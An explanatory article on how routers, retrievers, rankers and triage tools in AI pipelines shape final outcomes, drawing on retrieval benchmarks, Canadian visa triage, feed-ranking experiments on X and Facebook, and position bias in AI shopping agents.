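# How routers, rankers, retrievers and triage models shape the outcomes of AI systems

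## How a component that makes no decision can shape the outcome

Many AI systems are pipelines, in which each component, model or person works on what the previous one passes on. One stage, the decider, issues the final answer or decision. The stages before it are non-deciding components, which only select, order, route or prioritise. A search tool inside a chatbot picks the pages that the chatbot reads. A recommender system cuts millions of posts to a few hundred before a feed shows any of them, and a scoring model in a hospital or visa office sorts cases before anyone reviews them.

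Testing only the component that makes the decision cannot show how far the other components push a system away from what people want from it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that most safety research considers only individual models. They found that teams of agents can behave worse than the same agents working alone.

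### One request and one file

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The question first goes to a router, a component that chooses which model or process handles a request. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI launched a router in ChatGPT alongside GPT-5 to choose between a fast, cheap model and a slower, more capable one, and that about four months later it moved some users back to the fast model by default.

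A retriever then picks a few items from a large collection to pass on to the decider. It uses an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts close in meaning lie close together. The retriever compares the tenant's question with, say, 200,000 legal pages and returns the nearest 100. A ranker (called a reranker when it reorders a retriever's results) puts these in order, and the software forwards the top five. Those five pages, in that order, are the slate. The decider, a language model, reads the slate and writes the answer. If the page with this year's change in the law came seventh, the decider gives the tenant last year's rule in confident prose, even though it has summarised its five pages accurately.

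Recommender systems are built the same way. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes a first stage that uses little compute and aims for recall, meaning it should include the relevant items even if it also lets in many irrelevant ones. Ranking models that use more compute then remove the irrelevant items. This saves compute, but it means later stages can correct the first stage only when it includes a bad item, not when it drops a good one.

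Software can route files to human officials in much the same way. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), describes how the department handles applications for a visitor record. A tool checks whether a file needs a full review. Complex files go straight to an officer. For routine files, the tool approves eligibility by itself; an officer then runs the security and criminal checks, may overturn the tool's finding, and makes the final decision. A different tool for study permits only sorts files by complexity and the expertise they need, and officers with matching skills then process them. The study-permit tool is purely a triage model, one that determines which cases get attention, how soon or from whom, while the visitor-record tool also makes part of the decision.

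### Misalignment as a gap in outcomes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an AI system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that scientists still largely don't understand what goals or values, if any, today's systems have, and that much research therefore has a simpler aim, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

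Pipelines need a definition of misalignment that applies to the whole chain, including the people in it. Here it means the gap between the outcomes a system produces and those its users or operators intend, including systematic bias and harmful error. A system can be misaligned in this sense even if none of its components has goals. The definition is broad enough to count a stale search index as a source of misalignment, though many engineers would call it a bug. Users and operators may also intend different things. If a visa office wants short queues and an applicant wants a careful hearing, they will measure different gaps in the same system, so anyone reporting a figure has to say whose intention it uses.

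A component that makes no decision can widen or narrow the gap by keeping an item from the decider (exclusion), steering the decider's attention through the order of items (emphasis), changing who the decider is (assignment), or determining whose case gets examined, how closely and how soon (scrutiny).

### Exclusion and its ceiling

If a shortlist keeps only 4 of the 10 best candidates, even a perfect decider can find only those 4. If the shortlist holds a fraction r of the good items and the decider identifies a fraction q of the good items it receives, the system finds r × q of them. With r at 0.4, raising q from 0.8 to 1 increases the share found from 32% to 40%, the maximum for that shortlist.

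Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, put the ceiling in exact terms. Their systems have several "nominators", each proposing one item from its own pool, and a ranker that picks among the proposals. Regret is the reward of the best item in the whole collection minus the reward of the item chosen, and it splits into two parts:

regret = (best item overall − best item nominated) + (best item nominated − item chosen)

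The ranker can shrink only the second bracket. The size of the first depends on how rare good items are. In an experiment with Amazon product data, about 10% of the items earned the full reward. Ten nominators, each choosing one item at random from a separate pool, would still give the ranker at least one such item about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The first bracket made up most of the regret when there were few nominators, but the second became the larger share as their number grew. Likewise, the shortlist with 4 of the 10 best candidates is harmless to an employer who wants one good hire, but it does serious damage when the task is to find all ten or when only one item will do, as with the tenant's statute.

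Question-answering systems are often in that last position. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) tested an agent with limited memory that used FLAN-T5-large, a small, old language model, to write the answers. When given only the required fact, the model answered 74.7% of questions correctly. With the limited memory, the fact never reached the model in 52.7% of queries, and in another 12.7% the model received the fact but still answered incorrectly. The model scored zero without memory, so the effect of excluding a fact is about as strong in this test as it can be.

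Newer models show a similar pattern on long documents. *VELD-QA* (2026) compares a model's score when given exactly the pages that hold the answer with its score when given a retriever's top three pages. For GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models, most of the loss on this task came from retrieval. Their scores fell by 35–39 points when the retriever missed a needed page and by only 1.9–4.2 points when it found them all.

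### Emphasis and assignment

An item that reaches the decider can still lose because of its position in the list. The position effect is the change in an item's chance of being chosen or believed that is due only to that position. Experimenters isolate it by showing the same items in different orders and changing nothing else. A decider that weighed every item on its merits would cancel the effect, though it could not recover an item that had been excluded. The size of the effect depends on the decider's habits. A reader who stops at the first acceptable item gives every later item no chance, while one who reads the list twice may be barely affected.

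The other pages a retriever returns can also affect the answer. In *VELD-QA*, two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 25.9 and 19.9 points even when the retriever had found every needed page. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. The extra pages apparently interfered with reading the correct one.

Assignment also affects outcomes because models differ in this way. If a router sent a document question to Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-6 Astra, surplus pages would be far more harmful, even with the same collection, retriever and order. Assignment to people matters for the same reason. IRCC may move applications between its offices, so the office nearest the applicant may not handle the file. If one officer refused 10% of comparable files and another refused 20% (invented figures), a tool that moved a file from the first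 officer to the second would double its risk of refusal without making any recommendation about it.

### Scrutiny

*Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) by Canada's immigration department, IRCC, covers two tools for work permit applications made inside the country. Both use rules written by staff, with no machine learning. They can approve eligibility, but they cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. The department therefore concludes that the tools themselves cause no negative impacts, and it rates their effect on rights, health and economic interests as "little to no impact". IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* applies the same logic more generally. Under its rule, a tool that neither makes nor recommends an administrative decision needs no impact assessment, and the list marks the study-permit triage tool "Not required".

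The argument leaves out the comparison between applicants. Suppose the tool clears one of two equally eligible people and sends the other to full review, where officers approve most files but not all. The second person now has a risk of refusal that the first has largely escaped, and probably a longer wait. If an officer refuses the second person, the officer has made that decision, but the difference between the two applicants began with the sorting. As safeguards, IRCC trains officers to disregard the triage result and monitors whether they would reach the same positive findings as the tools. As the department describes it, this monitoring tests the approvals, so it would not reveal eligible people whom the rules had sent to full review.

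Triage can still shape the outcome when officers see none of the system's analysis. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment for Canada's overseas visitor visas. Officers there don't know the triage rules or receive the system's analysis, which guards against the system swaying them by what it emphasizes. But the triage still determines which files get a full eligibility review. The paper also examines Reddit posts in which applicants compared posted processing times that had risen from around 210 days to over 390, and wrote about job offers that would lapse and parents who might miss a birth. Only about 5% of the posts concerned this type of visa, and none can show that triage caused a delay, but they do show that waiting time is itself an outcome. The department also treats time as an outcome when it counts benefits, since faster decisions are the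 main gain it expects for work permit applicants. It expects triage to free officers to process complex files faster too. If that happens, people in the slower queue will be worse off only relative to other applicants.

### The component effect

To say how much a component matters, one needs a quantity. Let Y be the outcome, for instance 1 when an answer is harmfully wrong and 0 when it is not. Let S be the component, s1 the version under suspicion and s0 a reference version. The component effect is

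E[Y | do(S = s1)] − E[Y | do(S = s0)]

with the decider and everything else held fixed. E stands for the average over requests. The "do" means that someone installs the version, as opposed to looking up the cases in which it happened to run. The difference is a practical one. A sensible router sends hard questions to the stronger model, so the logs may show the stronger model making more mistakes. Only sending the same questions to both would reveal which is better.

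*Causality in the human niche* (2025) uses a garden hose to explain how an intervention can replace one mechanism and affect what happens downstream while the other mechanisms work as before. Turning on the hose wets the ground without changing how rain wets it. Similarly, a new ranker in a pipeline gives the decider a different slate, which may lead to a different answer, but it doesn't change how the decider turns slates into answers.

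*AuthTrace* (2026) increased the number of passages its retriever passed to the reader model from 5 to 15. The reader then received 76.7% of the evidence it needed, up from 67.2%, but only 9.9% of what it received was useful, down from 20.8%. Answer correctness rose from 54.8 to 61.4, a component effect of 6.6 points. The paper rightly ties this result to its particular reader model and context budget, since the same change might have lowered correctness with a reader as easily distracted as the Gemini models in *VELD-QA*.

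The definition leaves two choices open. The first is which reference version to compare the component with. A ranker may look harmful beside an ideal ordering and helpful beside a random one, and both comparisons are valid. The second is what "fixed" means for a decider that learns. *Discovering Agents* (2022) separates interventions made after an agent's policy is already set from interventions on the underlying mechanisms, to which the policy can respond. In the first week of a new triage tool, officers work as they always did. A year later, they may have noticed that cases marked routine rarely contain a problem and started to skim them. Both effects are real, and they can differ in size or even in sign.

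### Why "most of the misalignment" has no single meaning

The component effect concerns one change at a time. Trouble starts when two parts are faulty together. Take these hypothetical failure rates:

| | Decider sound | Decider faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker sound | 2% | 4% |
| Ranker faulty | 12% | 30% |

When both the ranker and the decider are faulty, failures rise by 28 points, from 2% to 30%. The ranker's share of that rise depends on which fault is introduced first. If the ranker's fault comes first, it adds 10 points (2% to 12%), or 36% of the rise. If it comes after the decider's fault, it adds 26 points (4% to 30%), or 93%. The same table can therefore support both the claim that the ranker causes about a third of the misalignment and the claim that it causes most of it.

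The discrepancy comes from interaction, the part of a combined effect that appears only when both components change. Alone, the ranker's fault adds 10 points and the decider's adds 2, which together would raise the failure rate from 2% to 14%. The other 16 points occur only when both faults are present, as when the ranker puts a misleading page on top and the decider uses it without checking it. The size of the interaction also depends on whether the effects are expected to add or multiply. The ranker's fault multiplies failures by 6 and the decider's by 2, so multiplying the effects would predict a rate of 24% and leave only 6 points to interaction.

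Epidemiologists were debating how to divide an outcome among causes that act together long before rerankers existed. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, give an illustrative table of lung cancer cases per 1,000 people: 1 with neither exposure, 5 with asbestos alone, 10 with smoking alone and 35 with both. Among people with both exposures, removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to 55, more than the total number of cases, because 21 cases needed both exposures and are counted twice. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, gives the extreme case of the intellectual disability that comes with phenylketonuria, which is 100% genetic and 100% environmental because it requires both a faulty gene and a substance in the diet. Krieger concludes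 that nobody should force shares of this kind to total 100%.

People who need a single split anyway can use the Shapley average, from cooperative game theory. It averages what each component adds over every order in which the components could be added. The ranker's share is (10 + 26) / 2 = 18 points, or 64% of the rise, and the decider's is (2 + 18) / 2 = 10 points, which together make up the full 28. Each share equals the component's effect alone plus half of the 16 points of interaction.

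Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, checked the method on a simulated agent whose runs went wrong only if two steps both failed. Testing one step at a time is misleading here. If the other step is held at its bad value, each step appears fully responsible, but if the other step is redrawn, neither appears responsible. The Shapley estimate gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, with a total of 0.909 against a true value of 0.91. The method quickly requires more computation as parts are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), getting exact values for five parts of a scaffold, the software around a language model that gives it tools, search, memory and instructions, required all 32 combinations.

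Other counting rules assign responsibility to different components. Removing one part at a time underrates parts that overlap. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which an agent with a reference contribution of 3 scored 0 under this rule. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step that caused the failure. Shah locates the cause of a single failed run at the latest step where deciding again would still have rescued it. In a pipeline, the earliest cause will tend to be a retriever, while Shah's rule will tend to point to the decider.

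The Shapley average is open to another form of Krieger's complaint. It divides jointly caused failures by a convention that makes the shares add up, so a component's share does not predict how much repairing it would help. In the table, fixing only the ranker cuts failures from 30% to 4%, a drop of 26 points, although its Shapley share is 18. An engineer choosing what to fix needs the first figure, while someone apportioning damages may prefer the second. Where all four rates are known, it is better to report them.

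In one early, carefully measured case, the interactions between components were small overall. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that captioned photographs in three stages: a detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model composed candidate captions, and a reranker picked one. Crowdworkers corrected each stage's output, and the rest of the system then ran on the corrected version. The share of satisfactory captions rose from 57.8% to 68.0% with only the detector's output corrected, to 59.3% with only the language model's, to 73.6% with only the reranker's, and to 86.9% with all three. The separate gains add up to 27.5 points and the joint gain was 29.1, so only 1.6 points came from correcting the stages together. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

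A good caption was among the reranker's top ten for only 80.8% of the images, so perfect reranking alone could not have reached 86.9%; that required better candidates from the earlier stages. Satisfaction fell from 57.8% to 57.1% when the workers corrected only the detector's list of activities, because the language model assigned a low probability to some combinations of the correct words and wrote a worse sentence from the corrected list. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) attributes such results to entanglement between learned components. Unlike ordinary software modules, these components have no explicit specification, so an engineer cannot count on improving the whole system by improving one of them.

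## The ranking of posts on X

The decider in a social media feed is the person reading it. Two field experiments on X, formerly Twitter, randomly changed what users saw and then measured their opinions. The randomization separates the effect of the ranking from users' existing views.

### From candidate posts to an order

In a 2023 blog post, Twitter explained how it filled its For You feed. Each time someone opened the feed, the system drew about 1,500 candidate posts from a pool of hundreds of millions. On average, half came from accounts the person followed and half from other accounts. A neural network then estimated the probability of ten kinds of engagement with each candidate, such as a like, a repost or a reply. The system combined these probabilities into a score for each post, sorted the posts by score, filtered them and mixed in advertisements.

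The score is a weighted sum, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained for the Knight First Amendment Institute:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. When Twitter published the weights in March 2023, a repost counted as much as two likes, and a reply as much as 27 reposts, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

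In an invented example, a reader has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. For a post insulting the reader's political party, the chances are 3%, 1% and 3%. If a like is worth 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 27, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.01 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.195. The insult scores 0.5 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.01 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.835, so it ranks far higher even though the reader is much less likely to like it. The real formula had other terms, including a large one for negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet", which might have lowered the insult's rank.

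Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared their For You feeds with posts from accounts they followed. X's ranker was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, and users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a study that asked Twitter users how individual posts made them feel. Posts chosen by the engagement ranking left them with a worse view of their political opponents than posts from a chronological feed did. Users may not want this, but the operator trained the ranker to bring in more replies.

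The published code isn't enough to work out how much any of this matters. Narayanan pointed out that the release left out the trained models, so outsiders could not run the system to find out why a post had reached a particular reader. X has since replaced that system. The code that X (2026) released in May ranks posts with a model adapted from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of that code, counts about sixty predicted actions and reports that a reply has 10 times the weight of a like, compared with 54 times in the 2023 figures. The experiments below tested earlier versions of the system.

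### Seven weeks with the ranker on or off

In 2023, X users could choose between the For You feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used that choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, surveyed them in July, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a second survey.

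Before the study, 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the ranker on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed. In each group, they compared people whose feed was switched with people who stayed on the feed they started with. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for switching on.

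| Outcome | Ranker switched on | 95% interval | Ranker switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 | +0.02 |

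None of the effects of switching off was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those moved to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common among those who were moved (40.9% compared with 33.4%). Their priority for issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, was 4.7 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7).

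Switching the ranker on did not change people's party identification, life satisfaction or affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party). The combined estimate for partisanship and affective polarization was −0.004 standard deviations, precise enough to rule out a shift as large as the one in policy attitudes.

Several of the intervals in the table come close to zero, so the individual effects could be very small. The evidence for an effect on the combined measure is stronger (P = 0.004), and using that measure also guards against picking out a few chance results from a long survey. About 85% of participants said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed. The main analysis groups everyone by assigned feed, whether or not they kept to it, so if anything it slightly understates the effect of using the ranker. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents,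 with Democrats' views hardly changing, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed, liberal posts 1.0 point more common, and posts from political activists 5.9 points more common, while posts from news organisations were 15.5 points less common. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the ranker promotes whatever engages people, and that in this setting the engaging political content happened to be more conservative. The experiment can't distinguish that explanation from deliberate promotion of conservative content, because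 either would produce the same feeds.

The For You feed reorders posts from followed accounts and adds posts from other accounts. The experiment therefore measures the component effect of the whole chain, from candidate selection to final order, and doesn't isolate the effect of position. The reference version is a chronological feed.

### Why switching the ranker off did not undo the shift

If losing the ranker for seven weeks had reversed its effect on users, their combined attitudes would have moved by about −0.12 standard deviations. The estimate was +0.02, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, inferred from the P value. This interval excludes a full reversal and even a half reversal.

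Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain this. A user who sees an activist's posts in the For You feed may follow that activist and then see their posts in the chronological feed too. People who had the ranker switched on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account (95% interval 0.5 to 7.0), and the increase was clearest for conservative activists. Switching the ranker off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

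The researchers also compared chronological feeds directly. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the ranker on than for people who had never switched (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5). The ranker's effect therefore persisted after it was turned off, whereas in most pipelines removing a faulty component stops the fault. The ranker had changed people's own choices, and their chronological feeds still depended on those choices.

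The evidence for the follows is good, but the claim that opinions persist because of them is an inference. Nobody in the experiment had the ranker switched on and then off again. The people whose opinions did not shift back were long-time users of the algorithmic feed, while those whose opinions shifted had deliberately chosen the chronological one. The two groups also differed in age, education and race. Reweighting the data to even out these differences left the results much the same, but it could not account for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release about the study, overstates the finding when it says the effects "are shown to persist even after users return to a chronological feed".

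The accounts people follow may also be only part of the reason, because people can keep an opinion long after they stop seeing the posts that led to it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could switch the ranker on for a group of users of the chronological feed, switch it off again, and restore the original list of followed accounts for half of them. If only that half returned to their earlier opinions, the follows would be responsible.

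### The Meta experiments

Before this study, the best evidence suggested that feed rankers had no effect on political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

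Two related experiments on Facebook changed the content of the feed instead of making it chronological. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that showing 23,377 users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. The other experiment removed reshared posts, which, according to the science news service Scimex, cut political news in the feed by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Polarization did not change significantly, but participants knew less about the news afterwards.

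These results would be consistent with those from X if a ranker's effects persisted after its removal. The chronological-feed experiment only removed the ranker, which most participants had used for years, and removing it on X had no effect either. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether offer some support for this explanation, since people who leave also stop seeing the accounts they follow. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, one such experiment in 2018 reduced political polarization. Another in 2020 lowered net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance.

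The studies' results also conflict less than their headlines suggest. Neither the Meta experiments nor the X experiment found an effect on affective polarization. The attitudes that changed in the X experiment concerned current events, such as the Trump investigations and Zelensky's standing, on which people may have had less settled views. The Meta experiments might also have found an effect on attitudes if they had covered equally recent topics, though according to the persistence account they would not have.

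The platforms also differed. Political information and news made up a small fraction of what Facebook users saw in 2020, while about half the posts recorded on X in 2023 were political. On Facebook, the chronological feed also showed users more untrustworthy content and less incivility, which could have had opposing effects on their attitudes. Switching a ranker on for Facebook users who have never had one would separate the effect of the platform from that of persistence, but nobody has run this test.

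All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that ranking may also affect what people write. If politicians and activists learn that angry posts reach more people, they will write more of them, and those posts will appear in chronological feeds too. The experiments can't detect this effect because they compare users on the same platform, and it reaches both groups.

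### Reranking from the browser

Switching a ranker on or off changes many things in a feed at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only the position of hostile political posts. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, the researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and had them install a browser extension. Whenever a participant opened the For You feed, the extension intercepted the posts before they appeared and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model then checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it showed at least four. The server then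 returned the feed in a new order. This added about three seconds the first time the feed opened, and the researchers imposed the same delay on the control groups.

The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts and raised exposure by 23%. The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The version published in Science, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective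 polarization* (2025), reports a shift of two points in either direction, with no detectable difference between the parties.

Short surveys in the feed showed anger falling by about 5 points out of 100 in the first experiment and rising by about 5 in the second. By the final survey, the emotional effects were no longer significant. Likes, reposts and time spent on X did not change significantly, although the study was too small to rule out small losses that a platform would care about.

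Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of the long-run rise in partisan hostility in the United States. This makes a two-degree shift easier to picture, but the rating was taken one day after the treatment, while the trend has lasted for decades. Oddly, removing nearly all hostile posts changed warmth by about as much as adding a quarter more. The intervals are so wide that the true effects may well differ, and the two treatments weren't exact opposites, since the added posts were chosen to agree with the participant's politics.

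The result is consistent with the seven-week experiment, which found no effect on affective polarization. That experiment compared X's ranker with a chronological feed, and the two feeds differ in entertainment, news, activism and much else. Piccardi and colleagues compared X's order with the same order after moving one kind of post. A ranker can have little overall effect on hostility even if changing where it places one kind of post does affect hostility.

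The extension also lets researchers audit a ranker from outside and repeat the test whenever the ranker changes. Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that experiments on platform features usually need the platform's cooperation, which companies rarely give, and that later changes to the platform may make the findings obsolete. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

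The extension receives only the posts X has already selected, so it can test the effect of moving posts up or down but can't recover posts that X left out. To add hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds. The extension also worked only in desktop browsers, and the researchers excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political.

### When only the order changes

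Moving a post far enough down a feed effectively hides it. Older experiments on search engines come closer to isolating the effect of position, because every participant could reach the same pages. *The search engine manipulation effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided participants in the United States and India. Participants read short biographies of the candidates in an election, said whom they would vote for, researched the candidates on a mock search engine, and then answered again. One group saw results favouring the first candidate at the top, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw results that alternated between the two candidates. Researchers now use a similar design to test AI agents that choose from lists.

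Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and many participants showed no sign of noticing the bias. The percentage is relative to a candidate's initial support, so a rise from 50 people in 100 before searching to 60 afterwards is a 20% shift, although only 10 people in 100 changed their minds.

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues replicated the effect in 2017 and tried to suppress it with warnings. Without a warning, preferences shifted by 39.0%. A notice that the results were biased reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed notice to 13.8%. Only alternating the results for the two candidates eliminated the shift. Warnings evidently help, but many people will still rely on the top results.

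The main objection is that these tasks make people unusually easy to sway. In several experiments, Americans chose between Australian election candidates they knew almost nothing about, and the mock search engine was nearly their only source of information. Real voters have party loyalties, friends and other news. The Indian experiment partly answers this objection, because the ranking still influenced undecided voters during the country's 2014 general election, though less strongly. A 39% shift from an even split would move about 20 people in 100 after a single search. On X, where people already had opinions and other sources of news, seven weeks of seeing different posts in a different order moved 5 to 7 people in 100 on the questions where it had an effect.

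## Product and tool lists shown to AI agents

When someone asks an AI agent to buy toothpaste, the agent chooses from a list of products ordered by the shop's ranker. Agents also choose from lists of tools, the outside services they call to check the weather or send an email. In both cases, several options would often work equally well, so their order can determine which one the agent picks.

### How position affects human shoppers

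Shops usually put popular products first, so high sales at the top of a list don't show that position itself increases sales. Raluca Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, avoided this problem by using data from an online travel agency that had shown some visitors hotels in random order. In a random list, the hotels at the top are on average no better than those at the bottom, so a difference in clicks or bookings must come from position.

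People clicked more often on hotels near the top of the list, but position had no effect on which of the clicked hotels they booked. Hotels far down the list lost bookings because few people opened their pages.

If agents worked the same way, order would hardly matter to one that takes in the whole list at once, because it inspects everything.

### Eight products in a mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues present ACES, a simulator that pairs an AI agent with a mock online shop. In the main experiments, from August 2025, the agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one for a customer with no particular requirements. Between trials, the software shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts. It also gave some products badges, such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Each model made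 nearly 4,000 choices across eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

With so much changing at once, a simple count of purchases per position would be noisy. The researchers instead fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice that gives each product a utility:

U = position + badges + price + rating + reviews + the product's own appeal

The chance that the agent picks product i is then

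P(i) = exp(Uᵢ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

Fitting the model sets the size of each term to best predict the choices. The last term captures the effect of whatever stays the same about a product, such as its brand and picture. The shuffling puts every product in every position, so differences in product quality can't affect the position term.

Adding an amount β to a product's utility multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row rather than the bottom row added 1.224, and being in the second column rather than the last added 0.557. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the second place in the top row therefore multiplies its odds by exp(1.781), or about 5.9. If the model chose the product 4.5% of the time in the corner (odds of 0.047), the move raises its chance to 22%. The table shows the same calculation for all three models, each starting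 from 4.5% in the bottom right corner.

| Place in the top row | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 29% | 5% |
| Second | 22% | 12% | 3% |
| Third | 20% | 12% | 7% |
| Fourth | 14% | 12% | 6% |

The best position for one model is mediocre for another, so a shop can't tell which position is most valuable without knowing which agent is shopping. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving from the bottom row to the top helped a seller about as much as halving the price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price rise of only 17%. These figures are averages because the statistical model assumes that a position adds the same utility to every product, so it would not detect a position that helped famous brands more than obscure ones.

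The shop's badges also affected what the agents chose. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, the "Overall Pick" badge raised that chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, and the "Sponsored" badge lowered it to 8 or 9%. Awarding such badges therefore gives a platform a second way to influence an agent's choice.

Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. The effect also persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so it did not come from the page layout. With the text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

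### A model update that changed the effect of the ranking

During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers reran part of the experiment on the new model with the same products, changing only their positions. The top-row term went from −0.07 to +0.59, meaning that being in the top row lowered a product's odds by about 7% with the old model and raised them by about 80% with the new one. Because the earlier penalty was so small, the change is closer to a new preference than a reversal.

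The update also changed which office lamp and which toilet paper sold best, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew between early August and late September even though no replacement was announced, while the other two models' preferences changed little. A component's effect holds only for a given decider, so a shop that measured the effect of its ranking in July could have had the wrong figure by autumn without changing its ranker.

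Tests of competence would not have caught any of this. When the researchers offered eight products that were identical except for a 10% discount on one, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the cheaper one every time, and GPT-4.1 missed it in 1.2% of trials. For this reason, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations should examine how agents choose as well as whether they complete their tasks.

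Besbes and colleagues report that position effects still differ between models in the later ACES results, which cover GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview.

### Reasoning effort

ACES left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and switched reasoning off in models that offered it, because the researchers considered it too slow for a shopping assistant. The results may therefore not carry over to shopping agents that use reasoning.

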